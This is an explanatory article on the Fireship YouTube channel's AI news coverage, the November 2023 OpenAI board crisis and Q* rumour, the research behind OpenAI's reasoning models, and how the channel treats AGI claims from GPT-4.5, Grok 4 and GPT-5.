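# Fireship on AGI claims, the 2023 OpenAI crisis and the heads of AI companies

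## The channel and how its news videos are made

Fireship is a YouTube channel about programming, created and narrated by the web developer Jeff Delaney. It has about 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million views, according to Electrify, a media company that invested in the channel in 2024. The channel became known for "100 Seconds of Code", a series that explains one programming language, tool or idea per video in about 100 seconds. A second series, The Code Report, covers technology news in three to five minutes. Much of that news is now about artificial intelligence, including new models, the companies that build them, the firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI in November 2023, and company heads' predictions of how soon machines will match people.

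Those predictions usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Companies define AGI differently, so two of them can agree about what a model does but disagree about whether it is AGI. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Frontier labs publish benchmark scores with most major releases, and a news video about a new model often starts from those scores.

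### From Firebase tutorials to technology news

Delaney started the channel in 2017 with a much narrower subject. It was first called Angular Firebase, after two Google products. Angular is a framework for building web pages that behave like applications, and Firebase is a service that gives an app a database, user log-ins and hosting without a server to maintain. YesPress' *Jeff Delaney*, an anonymous profile, dates the launch to 7 April 2017 and the renaming to 2019. It is a weak source, though Electrify also puts the founding in 2017.

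Patterson's *Fireship.io*, written for the programming site CodingCat, summarises a podcast interview from about 2020 that gave the reasons for the change. Delaney was using Angular and Firebase for consulting clients and noticed how few tutorials existed. The new name left room for other subjects, such as Flutter, Google's toolkit for mobile apps. The channel had nearly 275,000 subscribers at the time.

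Fireship's *Firebase*, a beginner's guide from February 2018, illustrates the channel's early style. It lasts almost 22 minutes and has hardly any jokes. Delaney builds a small web app on screen, adds a Google log-in, stores and queries some records, uploads a picture and puts the result online. Delaney likes Firebase because it is pleasant to work with, cheap for small projects and quick, claims that viewers could test by typing in the same code. Delaney adds that Firebase does not pay for the praise.

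The 100-second format was in use by December 2019, when Delaney published an explainer on Big-O notation, the standard way to describe how an algorithm's running time grows with its input. Some viewers loved the condensed style and others found it rushed, according to Patterson. The joking voice of the AI coverage had already found an audience in explainers on ordinary programming subjects. In April 2022 Delaney published "Java for the Haters in 100 Seconds", and he promises in its description to "roast" the language. The video has drawn 3.3 million engagements, according to LunarCrush, an analytics site that also reproduces the channel's video descriptions.

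The channel added news to its description later. An older version, still on the podcast directory Podder, mentions only tutorials. By about September 2024, the version on WizTracker, another analytics site, included "code tutorials and tech news". The channel then had 3.33 million subscribers and 674 videos, averaging about 700,000 views each.

Much of the news is about AI. Of 30 videos from January to July 2025 listed on the website thereflex.nl, 16 are mainly about AI products or companies. The rest cover subjects such as security holes, cloud outages, a quantum chip and bad C code. News videos sometimes get more engagement than explainers, but not always. According to LunarCrush, a survey of technology trends from 14 January 2026 had 1.4 million engagements, while an explainer on Microsoft's .NET two days later had 475,000. A December 2025 news video on Anthropic's purchase of the JavaScript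 tool Bun had 419,000.

### A news video, step by step

Fireship's *The Gemini Lie*, an episode of The Code Report from 8 December 2023, lasts four minutes and five seconds and has the same pattern as many later episodes.

Delaney starts with an event that is a day or two old. In this case, the event was Google's announcement of Gemini, a new family of models, and a promotional film in which Gemini seemed to watch a live video feed and respond to it. Videos in the series normally come out this quickly. One about a large Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 came out the day after the failure.

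The title then gives a verdict, usually a drastic one. Other examples are "Google's nano banana just killed Photoshop", about an image editor, and "OpenAI just made your entire tech stack obsolete", about a conference for developers. The video descriptions tend to be calmer. In the description of the image editor video, Fireship asks how good the model is "in the real world". In the description of "AWS just released its Cursor killer", about an AI code editor from Amazon, Fireship asks whether developers will really switch to it from Cursor and other rivals. Both titles state as fact what the descriptions leave open, so someone who sees only the title in a list of recommendations gets the stronger claim.

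The opening of the Gemini episode takes less than half a minute. Delaney first goes along with the excitement, saying that Gemini has made ChatGPT "look like a baby's toy" and has beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. He calls the film in which it follows a ball under three cups the most impressive part. Then he announces "just 1 small problem", gives the date and names the series.

Episodes usually center on a short technical explanation. According to its description, for example, a March 2025 video on OpenAI's image generator explains how the system works "with autoregression instead of diffusion". An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, whereas a diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. General news reports on the release could easily leave out this distinction.

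Delaney often tries a product when it is available, and several videos from 2025 are built around such a trial. In one, Delaney writes a code editor extension that runs on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. In another, Delaney connects Anthropic's Claude to a server through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving models access to outside data and tools. Like the old Firebase tutorials, these videos show steps that viewers can repeat. Delaney could not test Gemini Ultra, the version behind Google's best scores, in December 2023 because it was not yet open to the public. Instead, Delaney jokes about having made some phone calls to get access to "Gemini Ultra Venti Supreme Pro Max", mocking Google's product names.

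A sponsor's message normally comes near the end. Delaney then gives his usual sign-off, naming the series again, thanking the audience and promising another episode.

### What four minutes leave out

Delaney speaks 77 words in the first 24 seconds of the Gemini episode. At that rate the whole video holds fewer than 800 words, including the jokes and the sponsor's message. The 2018 Firebase guide opens faster, with 106 words in 28 seconds. Judging by these two openings, Delaney keeps the news videos short by covering less, not by talking faster. Episodes from 2025 are not any longer. For example, Fireship's *Grok 4 pushes humanity closer to AGI… but there’s a problem* runs for 3 minutes and 54 seconds.

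Conditions and qualifications are the easiest things to cut. A benchmark score depends on how many worked examples the model sees first, how many attempts it gets and who runs the test. The phrase "Crushed GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark" leaves out these details. The format also leaves little time to explain where a claim came from, so a company's own measurement and an outsider's can sound alike. A video made within two days of an announcement reflects what people knew at the time. Delaney can return to the subject in a new episode, but cannot revise the old one the way a newspaper can revise an online article.

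The irony causes a different difficulty, because Delaney delivers accurate claims and invented ones in the same deadpan voice. In the Gemini opening, he lists the model's victories and adds that it fell short only at "completing each other's sentences". The joke accurately reports a test result. Google's published comparison showed Gemini Ultra losing to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. Viewers who know the benchmark learn something from the joke, but others will probably take it for nonsense. The phone calls to Google a few seconds later are invented.

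The word "lie" in the title falls somewhere between the two. Google had edited its film, which gave the impression of a spoken conversation over live video. The company acknowledged that it had prompted Gemini with still frames and written text. It had also disclosed in a note under the film that delays and answers were shortened, and had published an account of the prompts. "Misleading" seems a fair description, but "lie" implies an intention to deceive, which is harder to establish. The comic setting lets Delaney use the stronger word without having to defend it. If the film had been entirely genuine, the title could have passed as one more exaggeration.

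However, the audience consists largely of programmers who know the style, and many of them surely discount a title like this one out of habit. The exaggeration is also fairly predictable, since it is mostly in titles, adjectives and product names. An explanation of how an image generator works, or a trial that viewers can repeat, is much better evidence of what Delaney thinks than a line about humanity's imminent replacement. Statements about the future, including nearly all predictions about AGI, are harder to judge because viewers have nothing to check them against.

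The known interviews with Delaney do little to establish what he believes. *Meet Jeff Delaney*, a 16-minute film by the developer job platform Honeypot, came out in July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT. Its description lists questions about programming and about how Delaney went from self-taught web developer to teacher of millions, but does not mention AI. In the earlier podcast, Delaney talked about entering machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, a site where participants try to build the most accurate model for a dataset, and giving them up for lack of time. That suggests he had some practical experience with the field before the current boom. Patterson's summary of the podcast does not mention AGI, and the conversation took place years before the events of November 2023.

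### Who pays

The channel's income has changed along with its subjects. In 2018 Delaney said that Firebase paid nothing. A video description from October 2020 invites viewers to sponsor Delaney for one dollar and to buy a paid membership to Fireship's own course site, where the start of every course is free. In February 2023 Delaney stated under a list of new databases that no company had paid to appear on it.

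Companies' sponsorships are now routine, and the sponsor's link often stands in the first line of the description. In a sample of twelve sponsored videos on LunarCrush, dated from September 2023 to January 2026, six carry an offer from Brilliant, which sells online courses in mathematics, science and computing. One has a link to Stream, a supplier of chat and video components for apps. The other five advertise AI tools for programmers:

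| Video | Date | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Bun is disrupting JavaScript land | 8 September 2023 | DevGPT, a code generator |
| Google's Genie model makes realistic worlds in realtime | 6 August 2025 | Warp, a command-line program with AI agents |
| OpenAI's new slop machine is open for business | 1 October 2025 | Blitzy, a code generator for large companies |
| OpenAI just made your entire tech stack obsolete | 7 October 2025 | Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains |
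| US-EAST-1 is humanity's weakest link | 21 October 2025 | Traycer, which coordinates coding agents |

These sponsors gain when programmers believe that AI agents are already useful and will soon be indispensable. The Genie video's description opens with a discount code for Warp, followed by the claim that Google DeepMind's simulated worlds are "potentially laying the groundwork for AGI". This does not prove that the sponsor influenced the script. Delaney also mocked OpenAI's Sora 2 as a "slop machine" in a video with an advertisement for Blitzy, another AI company. But Blitzy sells a code generator, so ridicule of another company's video generator does not hurt its business. A sponsored episode arguing that coding agents do not work would be a better test of whether Delaney is free to criticize what his sponsors sell.

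Other sponsors have different interests. Brilliant benefits if people think technical skills are still worth learning. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and regards AI as one of the gravest risks to humanity, appears to have sponsored the technology trends video of 3 January 2025. It wants viewers to take the dangers of powerful AI seriously, while companies that sell coding tools want viewers to buy them, but both messages depend on the idea that AI is advancing quickly.

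Ownership is less visible to viewers than sponsorship. Electrify says it partnered with Delaney in 2024 and has since been "developing new content, strengthening the team" and expanding the brand. The YesPress profile's statement that Fireship grew "without a media company, a production team, or a venture round" is therefore out of date, though it may be true of the early years. Electrify can deploy up to $85 million with backing from Capital D, a private equity fund. Neither the size of its stake in Fireship nor the price it pays for each channel is public, but it told the trade publication Tubefilter that the prices range from several hundred thousand dollars to many millions. In 2026 Electrify also invested in The Rundown, a daily newsletter about AI, so it now has a second property whose audience depends on interest in AI.

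The team matters more than the money for working out what Delaney believes. Electrify advertises to the creators it backs a chance to "transition away from day-to-day responsibilities". It is unclear whether Delaney has taken up that offer, and Electrify does not say who writes the scripts. An opinion in a 2018 video is safely Delaney's own, but one in a 2025 video may have started with a colleague.

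## Altman's firing, his return and the Q* rumour

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company. Fortune (2024) names the four members behind the decision as Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had texted Altman the day before to arrange a meeting at noon, according to HubSpot's timeline. In a public statement quoted by TechPowerUp, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over and that Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*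 that by Monday Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, had replaced Murati, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had hired Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and of the four directors only D'Angelo kept his seat.

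LunarCrush lists no Fireship video from between 17 November and 17 December 2023. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Gemini episode of 8 December, so Delaney may still have covered the story. But there is no title or description from that month to show which explanation of the firing he preferred, or which parts he treated as a joke. His later videos help a little. The description of a July 2024 video on Meta's Llama model links to an earlier one about an "Ex-Open AI Super Intelligence Company", evidently Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever had started that June. In September 2024 he mentioned Q* in an episode on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

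### Explanations available that week

The board stayed silent, so other people explained its decision. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause was a breakdown in communication, and he ruled out malfeasance and safety concerns (Fortune, 2023). Shear wrote on Monday that he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job and that they did not include any specific disagreement about safety. Shear's account probably deserves more weight than Lightcap's, because the directors had just hired him and he had been able to ask them.

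Other accounts did point to safety. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described in The Atlantic how people at OpenAI had fought over the speed of product launches. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) thought their article strongly supported the theory that the firing came from this conflict between commercial speed and cautious research. Sutskever's words fit that reading. When employees at a staff meeting called the firing a coup, he disagreed and said the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which he described as making sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* reproduces his answer from a report in The Information, a technology news site.

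Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, looking for ways to make it misbehave. In *Context on the OpenAI Board's Initial Decision to Fire Sam Altman*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded on 21 November, he said he had taken his worries to a board member and discovered that this person had never tried the model. His account suggests that directors knew little about the products they were supposed to oversee, though it does not explain the firing.

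The most dramatic theory was that OpenAI had built something frightening. Altman's own remarks had contributed to it. In September he had joked on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. On 16 November, the day before the firing, he told an audience that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the past couple of weeks. The Verge's *Chaos and lies* describes how "What did Ilya see?" became a popular meme.

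### The letter and the leak

On 22 November, after Altman's return was settled, Reuters reported a possible answer to that question. Two unnamed sources said several researchers had written to the board to warn that a discovery could threaten humanity. The sources connected the letter with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Given a great deal of computing power, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems, though only at grade-school level, but some researchers were very optimistic about where it would lead. Reuters had not seen the letter, which the sources described as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances.

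The Information published its own report the same day. It said that Sutskever's work had led to the breakthrough, and that two other researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had used it to build a model that could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before.

Within hours, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. OpenAI's official position was less clear. One of Reuters' sources said that Murati had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff, but a spokesperson said she had only alerted them to media stories and had not commented on their accuracy. A week later Altman more or less confirmed that Q* existed when he declined to discuss what he called an "unfortunate leak".

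The accounts of Reuters and The Verge are compatible if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors, but then the letter could not have caused the firing. The existence of Q* was therefore much better supported than its role in the crisis, although a short retelling could confuse the two. The summary of an early Effective Altruism Forum post, "Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs", says that the story "was then refuted", but The Verge's source had denied the letter and its influence, not the research.

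Synthedia's "What is OpenAI's Q*", an article in an AI newsletter, made the more useful objection that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect Q*, whereas other researchers had been able to inspect earlier advances such as the attention mechanism and diffusion models. Synthedia also argued that YouTube's and X's recommendation systems favor posts claiming that AGI is imminent. If so, a video maker had a commercial reason to choose the frightening version of the story.

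### What Q* probably was

OpenAI has not explained the name Q*, but its published research gives a fairly good idea of the subject. A language model solves a mathematical problem by writing out steps, and one wrong step usually spoils the rest. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, a 20-step solution is entirely correct only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

One remedy is to generate many solutions and have a second model, called a verifier, pick the best. The verifier can learn from final answers alone or from people's marks of right or wrong on every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a May 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers led by Hunter Lightman, compared the two methods. The researchers collected about 800,000 marks on individual steps and trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They multiplied these probabilities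 to score the whole solution. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and kept the highest-scoring solution to each. This method solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

Choosing among finished solutions is wasteful, because many of them go wrong near the start. A program could instead score unfinished solutions, drop the weak ones and extend the promising ones. This is search, and it is where the popular guesses about the name come in. A* is a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route. It ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. Q-learning is a method by which a program learns the long-run value of each possible action. In the simplest case, where an action always has the same result, the best achievable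 value satisfies

Q*(s, a) = r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a the action, r the immediate reward and s′ the situation that follows. The maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a mathematical problem, s would be the steps written so far and a the next step. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, and γ is 1, then Q* is the chance of finishing correctly after that step, provided the program continues as well as possible. Lightman's verifier estimated whether a step was correct, which is slightly different because a correct step may not help reach the answer.

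The Forum post combined the two guesses and compared the result to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players using neural networks and search. The comparison was reasonable, but the name Q* is weak evidence for it. Textbooks have used Q* for the best achievable value for decades, so a research team could have chosen the name without using A*.

AI Explained, a YouTube channel that covers AI research, got further by reading papers. In "Q* – Clues to the Puzzle?", made within days of the leak, its presenter opens with the alleged threat to humanity, as a more sensational channel would, but quickly adds that he does not claim to have solved the puzzle and that OpenAI has denied that the letter led to the firing. He then works from the Reuters report, which mentioned a team formed from two older groups, Code Gen and Math Gen. An old post by Altman praised a result from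 Math Gen and linked to *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The presenter bases his explanation mainly on that paper, so viewers could check his argument against it.

The channel had covered the firing with similar care. For *Altman Out*, made just afterward, the presenter says he read nearly every report and rumor he could find. A Code Report episode is too short to present a chain of evidence like the one from Reuters to Altman's post to the paper.

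### From Q* to o1

Two news reports connect Q* to OpenAI's reasoning models. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. In September, Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the newly released o1 was the model known inside the company as Strawberry. The Reuters report is the weaker evidence because it depends on an anonymous source.

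The people involved make it more credible. Lightman, lead author of the paper AI Explained had picked out, appears in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The investment firm introduces o1 there as the most general combination so far of language models and AlphaGo-style learning.

The technique had probably changed by then. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* describes a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The model gets better at noticing mistakes and trying another approach through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. Much of the searching therefore happens inside one long text, without a separate program that compares branches. OpenAI still used the older idea in one of the published tests, a difficult exam for American high-school students. The model solved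 74% of the problems with one attempt each, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish enough about the training to show whether it used step-by-step marks like Lightman's.

Delaney covered the release one day later in "OpenAI's new 'deep-thinking' o1 model crushes coding benchmarks". According to automatic subtitles on the language-learning site VoiceTube, he lists "GPT-5, Orion, Q-Star, Strawberry" as names that had leaked from OpenAI in recent months, then goes straight on to o1. He sensibly leaves out the letter and the firing at this point, since neither helps to explain the model. But the list mixes Q* and Strawberry, apparently earlier names for the work behind o1, with Orion, a different model that OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. Viewers could not learn from it that the rumor of the previous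 November had led to a product they could now use.

His technical explanation is sound for its length. He says that o1 relies on reinforcement learning and produces "reasoning tokens", pieces of text that help it refine its steps and backtrack. He also says that users pay for these tokens without seeing them, and that Google had already used reinforcement learning in systems for mathematics and programming. He is less careful with the scores. He credits o1 with a rise from the 11th to the 93rd percentile in programming contests, but OpenAI had obtained the higher figure with a version trained further for programming. Near the end he calls o1 basically GPT-4 "with the ability to recursively prompt itself", which leaves out the main difference between the two, the training he had just described.

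The best part is the trial, which gave viewers something to check after ten months of rumor. Delaney asks GPT-4o and o1 to write a version of an old MS-DOS game about a traveling dealer, which had once taken him about a hundred hours. GPT-4o's code does not compile at first, and several more prompts produce only a very limited game. o1's code compiles at once and follows his requirements, but the game gets stuck in an endless loop with a police officer, and further prompts add more bugs. He also tells viewers that o1 can reliably count the letter R in "strawberry", then admits that it failed when he tried. One game and one spelling question cannot measure a model's general ability, and the public had access only to a preview version and a smaller model.

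### Later evidence about the firing

The directors' account began to emerge before the end of November 2023. When Toner left the board on 29 November, she wrote that the decision to fire Altman was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and she denied any wish to slow OpenAI's work. A video from the first week was too early to include this, but any video made in December that still presented Q* as the likely cause would have needed to address her denial.

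Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By then the law firm WilmerHale had finished a review for OpenAI's new board. The firm concluded that the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner had an obvious interest in defending her vote, and the company had one in playing down a safety scandal, but neither attributed the firing to Q*.

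In 2025 Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, published a detailed reconstruction of the firing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its main findings, none of which concerns Q*. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors were surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Murati shared her doubts about him with board members, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document his conduct.

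Two of them do concern safety reviews, so honesty and safety are hard to separate completely. The directors could have had no objection to the speed of OpenAI's research and still have worried that they could not rely on what Altman told them about its risks. That would fit Shear's statement and explain why The Atlantic's reporters found a real conflict over safety, even though it was not the direct cause of the firing.

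Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which became public in late 2025, is the best answer to the question in the meme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recounts in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* that Sutskever had written a 52-page memo against Altman and a separate document about Brockman. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but said that it "was not feasible" earlier. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman, and three directors had left during 2023. The change in the board explains the timing without any discovery in the laboratory. A breakthrough in the autumn of 2023 might have added to his sense of urgency, but it cannot have been his original motive, because he was already considering the removal before then.

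Mowshowitz concludes that the fight was mostly about "ordinary business issues", as he had argued at the time. The testimony supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence of what Altman did. Sutskever testified two years after the events, which he had helped to cause, and he had publicly regretted his role. Much of his memo also relied on material from Murati, including screenshots, and he had not checked all of her accounts with the other people involved.

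## How the videos treat claims that AGI is near

The Q* rumor concerned a discovery that nobody outside OpenAI could examine. The AGI claims in later Fireship videos usually came with a product, so Delaney could try it or at least question its test scores. In the summer of 2025, he mentioned AGI in the titles or descriptions of three videos within a month, on the newly announced models Grok 4, Genie 3 and GPT-5.

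Delaney gives less attention to predictions with a date. At a meeting in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI roughly five years away and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put it much closer, according to an episode blurb on the podcast page for *Code AGI is Functional AGI (And It's Here)*. No known title or description of a Fireship video mentions a date that Altman, Musk, Amodei or Hassabis has given for AGI. Delaney may answer such forecasts in passing, but he does not seem to build episodes around them.

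He or his team wrote the descriptions. Most of what he says in these videos is available only through automatic summaries, which give an episode's topics but not his wording, and sometimes contain mistakes. Together, the descriptions and summaries suggest four reasons for doubt: the seller ran the tests, somebody profits from the excitement, the product disappoints in use, or progress is leveling off.

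| Video | Date | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Did DeepSeek R1 just pop the AI bubble? | 27 January 2025 | Money |
| GPT-4.5 shocks the world with its lack of intelligence | February 2025 | Disappointing product; progress leveling off |
| Meta's Llama 4 is mindblowing… but did it cheat? | 8 April 2025 | Seller's tests |
| Grok 4 pushes humanity closer to AGI… but there's a problem | 11 July 2025 | Seller's tests; performance in use |
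| GPT-5 is here... Can it win back programmers? | 8 August 2025 | Seller's tests; performance in use; small advance |
| The unhinged world of tech in 2026 | 14 January 2026 | Progress leveling off; money |

### GPT-4.5 and the plateau

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, known inside the company as Orion, on 27 February 2025. The title of Delaney's video, *GPT-4.5 shocks the world with its lack of intelligence*, parodies headlines that say this of every new model's abilities. Chaindesk's automatic summary of the video is poor and describes Orion as a person, but the outline of his argument is clear enough. He argued that the model cost more than any before it but could do little that was new. It invented facts less often than earlier models but still made serious errors. Delaney took this as a sign that AI was following an S-shaped curve instead of accelerating without limit, and he doubted that an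 even larger GPT-5 would do much better.

GPT-4.5's price was high. As Willison reported in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sent to the model and $150 per million that it generated, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output cost 90 cents with GPT-4.5 and 3.5 cents with GPT-4o. Willison noted that the two models accepted the same kinds and amounts of input, and that their training data ended in the same month.

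The comparison with o1 is less damning. o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so the same request cost 21 cents without hidden reasoning. Users also paid for that reasoning, and 10,000 tokens of it would have raised the total to 81 cents.

GPT-4.5's test results were weak for such an expensive model. Fortune (2025) reported that it appeared to trail Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, on scores users posted online. The Information noted that OpenAI itself admitted GPT-4.5 generally did worse than several other models.

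The joke about a lack of intelligence was fair as a comment on the benchmarks, but it was aimed at a claim that OpenAI had mostly avoided making, that this model was a step to AGI. Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", in a post quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The company instead praised its writing, its creativity and its feel for what people mean. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* illustrates this with a user who is upset about failing a test. GPT-4.5 offers a few words of comfort and asks whether the user would like to talk or be distracted, while the reply beside it starts on a list of suggestions. Coding tests and science exams do not measure that difference, and it is hard to say how much it matters.

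The plateau argument needs more than one disappointing model. The simplest S-shaped curve has the formula

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the midpoint, when growth is fastest. Long before the midpoint, the formula gives almost the same values as L · e^(k(t − m)), which is plain exponential growth. An observer at that stage cannot tell the two apart, and even a visible slowdown only gives a rough idea of the ceiling. There is also no reason to expect a single curve. If one method levels off while another is still in its steep early part, the field as a whole can keep advancing.

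GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an attempt to improve results through more pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Reasoning models such as o1 had already improved results in another way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason step by step, but GPT-4.5 could not. Delaney knew the difference, since he had covered Claude's release only days earlier in a video that compared it with other "thinking models". GPT-4.5 was therefore decent evidence that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains for the money, but weak evidence about AI in general.

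Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the large AI companies, was more careful on this point, though not in tone. In *Hot take GPT 4.5 is a nothing burger*, he took the model's release as proof that "pure scaling" would hit a wall "or at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns". At a wall, more computing power brings no improvement, whereas with diminishing returns improvement continues but each step costs much more than the last. Progress then depends on how much investors will pay and how quickly computing gets cheaper.

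### Grok 4 and the seller's own tests

Musk presented Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, on 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) recorded how his claims grew during the event. He first said that Grok was smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline at once. A few minutes later he said it was at "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that he said it was better than Ph.D. level. These changes came too quickly to reflect new test results.

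Two days later, Delaney granted in his title that Grok 4 had brought humanity closer to AGI, but his description undercut this by crediting Musk with "trust me bro" benchmarks, meaning scores that viewers have only the company's word for. It is reasonable to distrust such scores because a company can choose which tests to publish and which rival models to show beside its own, and some test questions may have been in the training data. None of this makes a particular score false, though, and an outsider can check it by rerunning the test.

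The independent firm Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the model beat the leading systems from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also beat them on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. It tied for first on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but trailed OpenAI's smaller o4-mini on scientific programming and came fourth on HumanEval, an older coding test.

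So Musk's claim to have the most powerful model was largely right on these benchmarks. The "trust me bro" joke now looks wrong about the scores, though it is still useful advice for the first days after a release. The claim of Ph.D. level in everything did not hold up. xAI reported a record score of 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This was Grok 4's most impressive lead, at nearly double the closest competitor's result, but the model still failed more than four-fifths of the test.

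Grok's results in practical use were also mixed. Alex Olteanu, a data science editor at the education platform DataCamp, told Scientific American that Grok was strong in mathematics and programming. But it did poorly when he asked it to analyze a 170-page PDF, and he expected it to struggle with companies' large codebases.

Delaney's other question in the description was whether Grok still called itself MechaHitler. The day before the launch, the chatbot had used that name and posted antisemitic remarks. Axios observed that Musk and his team did not mention the incident in their hour-long demonstration. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that when users asked Grok 4 only for its surname, it consistently answered "Hitler". A science exam cannot reveal this kind of failure. Delaney's question raised the issue of whether the company can control how its model behaves, which matters for any claim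 about powerful AI.

### Trying the product

Delaney tested Grok 4 and GPT-5 by asking each for a small app in Svelte 5, a recent version of a framework for building web pages. This is a sensible test for his audience because he knows the framework well enough to spot mistakes, and a recent version is harder for a model trained mostly on older code.

In Fireship's *GPT-5 is here... Can it win back programmers?* (2025), Delaney tries the model after a claim of "PhD-level" intelligence, this time from OpenAI. He writes in the description that "the benchmarks aren't adding up" and asks whether the model is a major step toward AGI or "just another incremental upgrade". According to an automatic summary of the video, part of his complaint was that OpenAI had published a chart with a misleading vertical axis. The axis does not affect the underlying numbers. Chaindesk's piece of the same title adds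 that he discussed the model's results on ARC-AGI.

GPT-5 then wrote an app that crashed because it misused runes, the markers Svelte 5 uses to track changing data. The model fixed the app when shown the error. Delaney apparently concluded that the model was useful but not powerful enough to replace programmers.

A failure in one such trial should shift a viewer's opinion of a model, but it would take a series of trials to settle whether the model is good or mediocre. If a good model completes this kind of task four times out of five and a mediocre one two times out of five, a failure is three times as likely from the mediocre model (60% against 20%). It is also unclear whether to count this trial as a failure, since a programmer who works with an AI tool expects to correct it once or twice.

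The trial covers one product on one day. It can refute the claim that GPT-5 already does a programmer's job unaided, but not a forecast, like those from Davos, that some later model will do so in five years.

### Who profits from the claim

In the known titles and descriptions, Delaney never accuses AI companies of using talk of AGI to raise money, as their critics often do, though he may well agree. He comes closest in the October 2025 description of a video about a household robot that costs $20,000. According to LunarCrush, he joked there that companies with "billions of VC dollars burning a hole in their pocket" would not stop before the robot apocalypse, but he did not claim that executives invent AGI forecasts for investors. In another video that month, he asked whether Alibaba's announcements could really put the company on the road to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best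 human experts in nearly every field). Alibaba had attached a $52 billion spending plan to that goal.

In the description of the January 2025 DeepSeek video, Delaney explains that chip stocks were in trouble because the Chinese model R1 had shown that a company could train a state-of-the-art reasoning model with minimal hardware. This is a reason to doubt share prices, but it doesn't weaken the case for AGI. If anything, it strengthens that case, since cheaper training makes powerful models easier to build.

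If self-interest would lead a chief executive to announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, the announcement gives listeners no reason to change their opinion. It is not evidence that AGI is far away, because the executive would have said the same thing if it were close.

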